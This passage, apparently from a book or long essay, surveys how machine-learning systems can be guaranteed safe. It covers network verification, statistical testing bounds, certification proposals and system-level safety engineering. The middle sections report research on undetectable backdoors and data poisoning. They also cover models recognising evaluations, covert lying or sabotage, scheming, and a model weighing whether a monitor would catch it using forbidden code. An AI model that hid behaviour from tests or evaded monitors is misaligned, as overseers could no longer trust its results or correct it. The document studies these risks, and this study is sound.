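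a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

y = a − b

The manufacturer wants to prove that the correction never exceeds 1.2 degrees.

1. **Input region.** The manufacturer states the inputs that the proof should cover, here every x from −2 to 2. There are infinitely many such numbers, so testing them one by one is not an option.
2. **Constraints.** The verifier writes the input region and the three equations as constraints and adds the opposite of the desired property, y > 1.2. If no numbers satisfy all the constraints, the property holds. If some do, they form a counterexample. The equation for y is linear and easy to handle, and the difficulty comes from the two maxima.
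3. **Bound propagation.** The verifier passes ranges through the network. Since x lies between −2 and 2, a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 1. Hence y is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This is correct but too loose, because it combines the largest a with the smallest b, and no single x produces both.
4. **Linear constraints for the neurons.** The verifier replaces each maximum with straight lines that enclose it. The graph of a lies on or below the line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so a ≤ 0.5x + 1. For b, it uses b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 1. Together these give y ≤ 0.5x + 1 and y ≤ 2 − 0.5x. The two limits cross at x = 1, where both equal 1.5, which is still above 1.2.
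5. **Case split.** The verifier now treats negative and positive x separately. If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and y is at most 0. If x ≥ 0, then a = x exactly, and b ≥ x − 1 gives y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property.

If the limit had been 0.8 degrees, the search would have found a counterexample such as x = 1, where y = 1.

Each neuron is either on or off, so a network with n neurons has up to 2^n cases. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10^90. The example had four cases but needed only one split, because the linear constraints settled the rest. Modern verifiers also avoid checking every case, using a method called branch and bound. They compute a bound, split only where it is too loose, and compute again.

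### From ACAS Xu to today's competition

The standard early test for such methods was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 small networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons, to recommend whether and how to turn based on speeds and positions. Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, proved properties of these networks by postponing case splits until they were necessary. Urban and Miné report that Reluplex usually took several hours and in one case more than two days. Its successor, Marabou, finished every ACAS Xu test within an hour.

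Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which has grown since 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 tasks on 553 networks. It also gives the current time limit for each of the 186 ACAS Xu tasks, which is 116 seconds.

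The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million weights. Its size alone is a poor measure of what a tool can prove, because some of the tasks allow changes to only a single pixel of the image. In another set of tasks, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The competition also includes vision transformers, which share their basic design with large language models. These have only two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, compared with many billions of weights in frontier language models, and they classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

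How often a proof succeeds depends on the network and the property. Ladner and colleagues report on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, meaning that small changes to an image should not alter the answer. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, had up to 1,000 seconds per image and ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images (5%). The results for four of the six classifiers show how much the outcome varies between networks.

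| Images and network | Largest change to each colour value | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and proved robust | No result in 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

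Even a change of 8/255 is hard for a person to notice, but the network trained to withstand it classified only 57% of unchanged images correctly, compared with 84% for the network trained to withstand the smaller change. The wider network was slightly more accurate than the standard one but much harder to verify.

The verifier can also be wrong. In the competition, a correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, and two sets of tasks exist mainly to catch faulty verifiers. The second-place tool, vibecheck, was built over two months with an AI coding assistant. Coq is less vulnerable to verifier errors because it checks every proof with a small trusted core, however the proof was produced. A certifier who relies on a neural network verifier must either trust far more code or obtain a proof that a simpler program can check.

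### Testing without a failure

Testing gives a weaker kind of guarantee, but it works for a network of any size. Suppose that a fixed model fails on an unknown share p of the inputs it will meet in use. A tester draws n of these inputs at random and independently of each other, and the developer has not used any of them to train or choose the model. The probability that the model passes all n tests is (1 − p)^n. If p is greater than 1 − δ^(1/n), this probability is below δ. After n tests without a failure, the tester can therefore say with confidence 1 − δ that

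p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the bound is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. To show that a model fails on at most 1% of inputs, the tester needs 0.99^n to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least 299.

The finite-class bound needed 555 million examples for the same 1% because training uses the examples to pick a network from H, and any bad network in H might fit them by chance. In a test, the network is fixed before the examples are drawn, so only that one network could fit them by chance, and |H| is 1.

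The saving shrinks if the developer uses the test to choose a model. If there are 1,000 candidates and the developer may deploy any that passes, |H| is 1,000 and the formula gives about 990 examples. That is still a small number, but the developer has to count every candidate, including the ones that failed. A tester who wants to allow one failure must also decide that before testing, and then needs 473 examples instead of 299.

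The number of tests needed rises in proportion to the reliability they must show. Showing that failures occur at most once in 10,000 tries takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Civil aviation allows the most dangerous failures at most once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, applied statistical certification to a network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. Two of them worked for Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. Their safety analysis allowed the detector at most one failure per 10,000 approaches. They tested it in a simulator, with an algorithm that concentrates on the conditions where failures are most likely rather than drawing approaches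 at random. They deliberately stopped the demonstration early and estimated 5.8 failures per 1,000 approaches, which is 58 times the permitted rate. They suggested remedies such as using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway.

Such a search needs far fewer simulated approaches than random testing. But its result is an estimate from a statistical model of where the detector fails. The estimate has no confidence level like that of the zero-failure bound, and it depends on how realistic the simulator is. The 3,488 real images that Durand and colleagues set aside for certification could not make up for these limits, because they came from only nine flights and images from one flight resemble each other. If each flight counts as one independent example, nine flights without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the detector fails on at most 28% of flights.

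Durand and colleagues also argue that certification requires tracing only the finished model, with its weights, and the test data. They regard records of the training data as good internal practice that might not be critical for the certificate. They are nearly right about the zero-failure bound, because its proof doesn't depend on how the model was produced. However, someone still has to show that none of the test data was used in training.

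### Where proofs and tests stop short

Researchers most often prove local robustness, which means that no change of up to a given size to a particular image alters the network's answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on certified robustness, warn against treating local robustness as security. The proof shows that the answer stays the same but not that it is right. If an attacker has already altered an image so that the network overlooks a pedestrian, a certificate for the altered image may show that the network reliably overlooks her. In Cullen and colleagues' extreme example, a classifier that always returns the same answer earns a certificate for every input but is useless. Certificates also usually cover only limited changes to each pixel, so they don't protect against an attacker who rotates the image. They can even help attackers by revealing where not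 to look for a successful attack.

Written specifications leave things out even without an attacker. One set of VNN-COMP tasks is about recognising when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each question into a list of 30 numbers, which a network with about 4,000 weights then classifies. To specify "all questions with this meaning", the researchers generated rewordings of a question and took the smallest box containing all their number lists. A verifier can prove that the small network classifies everything in the box correctly. But a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the much larger language model that produces the numbers.

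A property proved for a network may also fail when the network runs on a computer, because computers round numbers, while most complete verifiers, as Urban and Miné note, reason about exact real numbers. In the usual 64-bit format, for example, a computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 and gets 0.30000000000000004. The order of additions can also change the result, so two computers may give different answers with the same weights. Ladner and colleagues describe the effect on the competition, where earlier rules allowed small violations of the specification, so one tool could prove a property while another found an accepted counterexample to it. Under the 2026 rules, every proposed counterexample is run on a fixed version of the software, which makes the verdict repeatable but does not show how the network behaves on other machines. An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a limit of 1.19 when 1.2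 is required, as long as somebody has shown that the rounding errors are smaller than that margin. Some tools, including PyRAT, which came third in 2026, can also account for rounding in the proof itself.

Tests run on the actual software and so include its rounding, but they cover only the distribution the tester drew inputs from. If all 3,000 of the shuttle's recorded crossings took place in dry weather, they show only that the network misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in dry weather. If a tenth of real crossings happen in rain and the network misses 5% of pedestrians then, the overall miss rate could be as high as 0.59%, nearly six times the limit. A chatbot's inputs are even harder to sample, because its users choose them and some users look for failures. Even without such users, a chatbot that passes three million random tests may still fail once in a million prompts, which would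 mean 100 failures a day if it receives 100 million prompts daily.

### A proposal for statistical certificates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes basing AI regulation on statistical tests. A public authority would set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of disturbances that a system has to tolerate, such as glare or camera noise. The developer would then have to show that the system meets these requirements. Testers don't need access to the weights, and they can repeat the test after every update. Setting the limit publicly before testing is an improvement on letting the developer decide afterwards what counts as good enough.

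A tool called RoMA adds many random disturbances to one image and records how much confidence the network gives to the strongest wrong answer each time. If these values follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the distribution to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. An extension, gRoMA, averages this rate over many images and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average can lie from the true average.

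Levy and Perl cite a comparison on ACAS Xu networks in which RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. This is good evidence that RoMA works for moderate failure rates. But their main example is an emergency-braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, and an estimate that may be off by one percentage point can't distinguish a rate of one in a billion from one in a thousand. The normal distribution is also a weak basis for such a claim. A failure with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the mean, but a sample of 1,000 disturbances seldom reaches beyond three and a half, so the test for normality has no data to check that far out.

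Levy and Perl say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many images are needed for a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, but they do not give the number. The margin of error would have to be no larger than the limit, which requires ln(100) / (2 × 10^(−18)), or about 2.3 × 10^18 images, compared with about 4.6 billion for the zero-failure bound. The braking example also compares a failure rate per image with a limit per hour, although a camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour. Levy and Perl present the example as a proof of concept and report no measurements from it.

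Their scheme has several of the limits described above. It does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range. Levy and Perl acknowledge this, and they note that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. When language models are tested with random typing errors, the confidence values often fail the test for normality, so the formal guarantee does not apply even where the estimates turn out to be accurate. The most serious gap for a braking system is that gRoMA starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so it does not count pedestrians whom the network misses in clear images.

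A regulator could keep the public limit and replace the measurement with a simpler one. The tester draws a fresh image for each trial, applies one random disturbance from the agreed range and counts every miss, even if the network would also have misclassified the clear image. This method doesn't assume a normal distribution. For a limit of one miss in 1,000 at 95% confidence, 2,995 images without a miss are enough, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million.

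## Why a finished model's training history still matters

A public limit combined with random testing, as suggested for the braking system, treats the network as a finished product and ignores how its maker trained it. The case for also looking at the training has four premises:

1. Tests cover only a sample of the inputs a model may receive.
2. A model may behave differently outside that sample, because a rare input sets off the difference or because the model can tell a test from real use.
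3. Nobody can reliably find such behaviour by inspecting the weights.
4. The training history can reveal the behaviour or make it less likely.

If all four premises hold, evidence about the finished model alone can't support a strong guarantee, and some of the confidence has to come from evidence about how it was trained. The first premise is true of any model too large for a formal proof, but the other three are less certain.

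### Rare triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody builds into a model and that only certain inputs trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the company may have trained the model so that a tiny change to any application, such as different final digits in the amount requested, secures approval. The company could then sell this trick to applicants.

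The zero-failure bound is still correct in this case, but it doesn't protect the bank. A model that makes no errors on 3,000 random applications may still approve every application from a customer who has paid for the trick. Once such customers apply, the bank's applications no longer come from the distribution it used to test the model.

### What a hostile trainer can hide

Inspecting the weights doesn't always help either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a hostile trainer can deliver a backdoored model that no test using a feasible amount of computation can tell from a clean one.

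One version of the result applies to any classifier, but only if the tester is limited to submitting inputs and reading outputs. It assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, which much of internet security also depends on. In the stronger version, the tester also has the weights, the training data and the random choices. This version covers two simple learning methods, one of which trains networks with a single hidden layer, and it relies on mathematical problems that researchers believe, but have not proved, to be hard. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a record of the data and code would not reveal the tampering.

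The stronger version does not cover the much larger networks behind today's language models. It also concerns a trainer who deliberately deceives, and gives no reason to expect such backdoors from ordinary training. It rules out only efficient tests, so somebody could still in principle check every input of a fixed network, as noted earlier.

Wherever an undetectable backdoor is possible, no efficient tool can regularly prove networks robust, even clean ones. A backdoored network is not robust, so no proof of its robustness exists. An efficient tool that regularly proved clean networks robust would therefore distinguish them from backdoored ones, making the backdoor detectable.

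An attacker who can influence only the training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can teach the model a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the procedure and recover that rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted this pattern.

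Kaneko leaves open how the defender would find examples of triggers, which may be the hardest part. The proof also doesn't apply if the attacker can choose the random numbers or edit the weights directly. Training records are therefore useful even when they can't show that a model is clean. If they show that an attacker could have changed only the labels, they rule out the kinds of backdoor that are hardest to find.

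### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) look for ways to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to washing one's hands to remove germs that nobody can see.

A simple example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers, which wrap around at a fixed limit like hours on a clock. The program gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. Each of the three calls goes wrong 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. If the user repeats this with many values of u and takes the most common answer, it is almost certainly right.

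Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a simple function, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The defender doesn't need the model's weights or any knowledge of its origin. The model only has to be accurate on average, which a test can establish. A guarantee for such tasks therefore doesn't require the training history. But the defender must know that the correct answers have this simple structure, and nobody knows of such a structure for the questions people ask a chatbot.

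More general remedies are less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that some backdoors survive further training. Adding random noise to the inputs can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large an input change triggers it.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

Hidden behaviour can arise without a hostile trainer. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, can grow during ordinary training. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI, compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run. The run was meant only to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The model's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 2.0% of samples from the early version and 20.6% of samples from the late one.

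Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) later explained in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this run was part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The increase came from alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The model's reasoning never mentioned alignment tests during capability tests, so it had not just started mentioning them everywhere. Reasoning about grading and oversight in general rose on both kinds of test, and newer training runs show similar increases.

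Figures for other models measure different things, so they are not directly comparable:

- Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned evaluations in 20% of cases early in training and 80% late in training.
- For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for signs in the model's internal activity. It found that the model considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings.
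- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, calls the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading "significant, and not always verbalized".

Li and colleagues also tested the ability directly by asking 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each commercial family did best. The task may have been easier than it sounds, because the tests tended to be short questions while the real use included many coding sessions. The experiment also didn't measure how often models make this distinction unprompted.

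A model's awareness of being evaluated matters for safety only if it changes the model's behaviour. Apollo Research found that reasoning about an evaluation made o3 less likely to take covert actions, such as lying or sabotaging work. Training against such actions reduced their rate in o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but mentions of evaluation rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognising the tests.

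The effect doesn't always go in that direction. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that misbehaviour stayed frequent in several tests where the model often reasoned about grading. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a test because it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

### What recognition does to a test result

A statistical guarantee requires test inputs from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use. If the model can tell the two apart, they come from different distributions. This is a problem only if the model's behaviour depends on the difference.

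Suppose that an agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Let q be the share of test tasks that it mistakes for real use, and f its failure rate on tasks that it takes to be real. The chance of a failure on a random test task is then q × f. After n tests without a failure, the zero-failure bound says with 95% confidence that q × f is at most about 3/n, so

f ≤ 3/(nq).

If an agent recognises none of 3,000 tests, q is 1 and f is at most 0.1%. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, q is 0.1 and the limit rises to 1%. If it recognises 999 out of 1,000, q is 0.001 and the limit is 100%, so the tests provide no information about real use.

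The agent may recognise tests without mentioning them, so counting its mentions gives only an upper limit on q, while the guarantee requires a lower limit. A falling count can also mislead. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that Anthropic's measure of spoken awareness improved between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. However, other analyses suggested that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

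Testers can avoid much of the problem by replaying requests from real users. This works well for single answers but is harder for agents, because the tester has to simulate everything that happens after the agent's first action, and the agent may recognize the simulation as a test. Real traffic also contains few situations in which a model could do great harm, so testers have to invent them.

### Clues from earlier in training

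Outside testers usually see only the finished model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that by then it may be too late to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model escapes detection if it avoids misbehaving while people are watching and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do when they are not. Apollo Research thinks it likely, though it says it is very uncertain, that one of these conditions does not yet hold earlier in training.

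The training of o3 shows how much a model can change before release. In one test, which pressures the model to falsify a log, the late version from the capability run reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9% of samples and misbehaved in 95.2%. For the released model, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether later training gave the model better reasons for behaving well or taught it not to write down its reasoning about grading or oversight. A tester with only the released model would see a good result and have no reason to investigate which had happened.

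Examining a finished model more closely may not reveal whether it is misaligned. In an auditing game, researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave and test whether auditors notice. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, notes that in the auditing games in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, auditors failed to catch such a model that was similarly capable to Mythos Preview. It adds that if Mythos Preview were misaligned, tests of its alignment would probably be less reliable than they otherwise seem.

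Apollo Research proposes that outsiders test versions of the model saved during training, inspect the training data and rewards, and review the developer's decisions along the way. Those decisions matter because developers often respond to bad behaviour by changing the training and trying again. Each change may be sensible, but many rounds can amount to selecting a model that looks good on the tests. Applying the zero-failure bound then requires counting all the candidate models, which outsiders cannot do without a record of the training.

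Reviewing a model's training history is difficult because assessors would need access to some of a company's most valuable secrets, and because nobody has yet observed a scheming model in the wild on which to test the methods. Some developers already do part of this work themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes a review of the training data that covers reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

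### How outsiders could check the record

A developer could give assessors a false history, so assessors need a way to connect the records to the weights. In ordinary software, an engineer can recompile the source code and compare the results. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that this generally fails for AI, because two training runs with the same code and data can give different weights. Repeating a large run would also be very expensive.

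The option that takes the least computation is a signed record. For every data file and program, the developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file, and then signs the list of hashes. This takes little more computation than reading the files once. The record proves that the files are still the ones the developer listed, but not that the developer trained the model on them or listed everything.

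To produce a proof-of-learning transcript, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training, along with the data and random numbers used in between. A verifier then reruns some of the segments between saves and checks that each one leads to the next saved weights. For a model with 100 billion two-byte weights, each save takes up 200 gigabytes, so 10,000 saves take up two million gigabytes.

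If the verifier reruns 100 randomly chosen training segments out of 10,000, the check takes about 1% of the original computation. It has a 95% chance of exposing a trainer who tampered with 300 segments, but only a 1% chance of exposing one who tampered with a single segment. Random checks miss rare tampering for the same reason that random tests miss rare triggers. The verifier also has to accept small rounding differences, so a trainer can hide small changes within that tolerance.

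A developer can produce a cryptographic proof that each training step followed the stated algorithm, which a verifier can check without repeating the training. Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with them is enough to plant a backdoor. The verifier could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest. A more serious limitation is that the method suits a customer who specifies the algorithm and only rents computing power, whereas a frontier developer chooses the algorithm and the data itself.

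Hardware attestation relies on a security chip in the training computer. The chip records hashes of the software that loads at startup, then of the training code, the data and the resulting weights, and issues a certificate that links them. Aguirre and Millet describe a working prototype, AICert, built by the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security. It covers only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. As of 2024, no third party had audited it, and nobody had tested how well it withstands attack.

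### An accurate record of an unsafe procedure

All four methods can at best show that a developer followed a certain procedure, not that the procedure produces safe models. Aguirre and Millet conflate the two when they write that a verifier could use their system to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, though they later acknowledge that it doesn't yet detect poisoned data. A certificate proving that a company used a particular data set is valid even if that data set contains a backdoor.

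The o3 run shows the same gap without an attacker. Mentions of evaluation increased tenfold without anyone tampering with the data, the code or the random numbers. A perfect record of the run would still have confirmed that OpenAI trained the model as planned.

A record showing that CompCert compiled a program is valuable because CompCert's developers proved the compiler correct. No comparable proof exists for the training of a frontier model. Until one does, a verified history mainly helps by ruling out particular dangers, such as secret changes to the weights, and by helping testers decide where to look. For example, Apollo Research's proposal to test earlier versions of a model depends on knowing that those versions led to the released one.

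### Limits that hold for any weights

A guarantee can also avoid depending on training history by limiting what the model can do. Suppose the bank's model can approve loans of at most €2,000 each, and a separate program stops it after 100 approvals a day. Even if a hostile trainer controls every decision, the bank lends at most €200,000 a day through the model. If the first missed payments reveal the fraud after 90 days, the loss is at most €18 million. This limit holds for any weights, however the trainer produced them. The program that counts approvals is also short enough to verify formally.

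For narrow tasks, this is often a better basis for a guarantee than a training record, but it becomes weaker as the model gets more freedom. An agent that writes software and uses the internet can cause harm in ways that no simple count captures, and tight limits would make it much less useful. The agent may also look for gaps in the limits. In one of the tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, the instructions forbade the model to use code for its calculations, and the model considered in its reasoning whether anybody would notice if it used code anyway. It decided to obey because a monitor could see the code.

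## Guarantees about a system in use

The limit on the bank's losses holds whichever model the bank uses. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go much further in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can ask whether a model is safe without first saying where and how people use it.

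### The argument from missing context

The essay is mainly about misuse, and its argument has four steps:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on what somebody does with it. A phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment, may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The text is an ordinary email, and the harmful part is the web page or file behind the link.
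2. The model has no access to that part, because the person who requests the email can keep it to themselves.
3. A model without this information can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The only way to make it refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails.
4. Defences against misuse therefore belong mainly outside the model. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

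More exactly, the third step is that the model refuses a given request with the same probability whether a criminal or a marketing department sends it. A model that refuses the request from 90% of criminals therefore also refuses it from 90% of marketing departments.

Training a model to be truthful runs into the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. A propagandist could ask a perfectly truthful model to summarise real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. The essay also argues that the information needed to make biological weapons is already on the internet and that the hard part is the laboratory work. That was a judgement about the models of 2024, and better models can overturn it. They are less likely to overturn the essay's other point, that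 most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology.

Narayanan and Kapoor grant two exceptions, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and copyrighted text that a model has memorised, because these outputs are harmful however they are used. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as well, but a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person shown has consented. Many developers nevertheless block all nude images, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a worthwhile trade-off. So even where harm depends on context, a developer can build the protection into the model if a blanket refusal blocks little legitimate use, though refusing to write any emails would block far too much.

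The second step is weaker for agents than for a model that writes a single email. An agent that searches social media for a victim, writes the email, takes over the account and hides its traces has access to most of the context. An attacker can split the work into harmless-looking pieces, but then has to do more of it by hand. The company that runs the model can also examine all the requests from one account together, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is far easier than judging each request as it arrives. This check doesn't cover people who run downloaded weights on their own computers, because it is part of the company's service.

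### What remains of the disagreement

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or where it is used. He wrote that finding the best place to intervene takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding one or the other don't help.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor want models to refuse requests for images of child abuse, and they say that testing and aligning models is not useless. Their main claim is about what anyone can conclude from the model alone, while O'Keefe is talking about where to act. Both can be right, because safeguards in a model can prevent harm even if nobody can calculate the rate of harm from the model alone.

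When attackers can hide their purpose, how much protection against misuse to build into the model depends on how much useful work its refusals would block and how well defences outside the model perform. The right amount will therefore differ between phishing and nude images.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents. A pedestrian in front of the shuttle bus has no reason to deceive its camera, so the second step of the argument fails. The first step still holds, because a missed pedestrian is harmed only if she is close to the bus and the backup radar also fails. A guarantee for the bus needs the network's miss rate, which is a property of the network, and several figures that are not in the weights.

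### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers have long assessed machines in the setting where they are used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety. Engineers start from a hazard, such as a syringe pump that delivers a drug at the wrong rate, trace it back to faults such as a sticking valve, and add controls until the risk is acceptable. The paper uses "upstream safety" for the work of frontier developers, who test a model's general capabilities, largely without a particular use in mind, and then retrain the model or add safeguards.

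They use a humanoid robot to show why the place matters. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance workers, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work.

Some standards allow a halfway solution. The car industry's ISO 26262 lets a supplier analyse a part as a "safety element out of context", without reference to a particular vehicle. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to every wheel, to the rear axle and both front wheels, or only at the back. The supplier had to consider every arrangement, which was more complicated than analysing a specific car. This was only one project, but the difficulty should be greater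 for a general-purpose language model, because customers can use it in far more ways than they can fit a motor to a car.

It is also hard to interpret upstream test results without knowing how the model will be used. McDermid and colleagues note that jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, succeed in tens of percent of attempts in some evaluations, while safety engineers may allow at most one unsafe failure in a million hours. They don't conclude that the models are unacceptable, because acceptability depends on what else has to go wrong before somebody is hurt.

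McDermid and colleagues propose to connect the two kinds of work. Developers would describe how a general-purpose model tends to go wrong, and engineers would work out what this means for each application. For example, if a model performs poorly on unfamiliar data, the makers of a self-driving car would ask whether German road signs differ enough from French ones to send the car on an unsafe path. In the safety case, an argument about the general-purpose model would support one about its specialised version, which would in turn support one about the whole vehicle. They describe how to translate general weaknesses into specific hazards as an open research problem.

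### One network in two towns

On the shuttle's route, a pedestrian crosses close enough to require braking about ten times a day. Suppose that the bus runs ten hours a day, and that in one of every hundred such crossings the pedestrian can't get out of the way. Dangerous situations, in which only braking prevents a collision, then arise 0.01 times an hour. The network misses the pedestrian in 0.001 of them. Assume, more cautiously than before, that the radar fails in 0.01 of the cases that the network misses. The collision rate is the product of the three figures:

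0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10^−7 an hour.

If the company sends the same bus to a busier town with one dangerous situation an hour, the rate rises to 10^−5. If the bus stays in the first town but the radar fails in 20% of the cases that the network misses, the rate is 2 × 10^−6.

| Setting | Dangerous situations per hour | Share the network misses | Share of those in which the radar fails | Collisions per hour | Collisions per year with 1,000 such buses |
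|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10^−7 | 0.4 |
| Busier town | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10^−5 | 37 |
| First town, related failures | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 2 × 10^−6 | 7 |

The weights are the same in all three rows, and so is the network's miss rate.

Separate tests of the two sensors would not reveal the problem in the last row. Suppose that 2% of dangerous situations occur in heavy rain but account for half of the network's misses. Suppose also that the radar fails 40% of the time in heavy rain and 0.2% of the time otherwise. The radar then fails in about 1% of all dangerous situations, as in the first row, but in about 20% of those that the network misses, because half of them occur in heavy rain.

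The important figure is therefore the radar's failure rate when the network has already failed, and measuring it takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is at most 1%, the company needs 299 cases in which the network missed a pedestrian, with the radar stopping the bus in all of them. At one miss per 1,000 crossings, collecting those cases takes about 300,000 crossings. Engineers can save time by re-enacting known misses with a dummy in front of the radar, but the result covers only the kinds of miss they already know about.

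Looking at the whole system also gives the company more ways to reduce the risk. To get back to 10^−7 in the busier town, it could improve the network until it misses only 1 pedestrian in 100,000, and then test it on another 300,000 crossings. It could also ask the town for barriers and traffic lights that prevent 99 out of 100 dangerous situations. But the company has to measure again in every town how often dangerous situations occur.

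Fixed rules for combining test results can go wrong in the same way as the radar calculation. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), proposes software that attaches a machine-readable safety claim to each component and calculates the claims for the whole system. In one example, two image classifiers with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, and the pair is given the lower score as a conservative estimate. But if the scores are the shares of attacked images that each classifier gets right, the pair can score below 0.6. If both classifiers must be right for the pair to be right, and they fail on different images, the pair gets only 40% of attacked images right.

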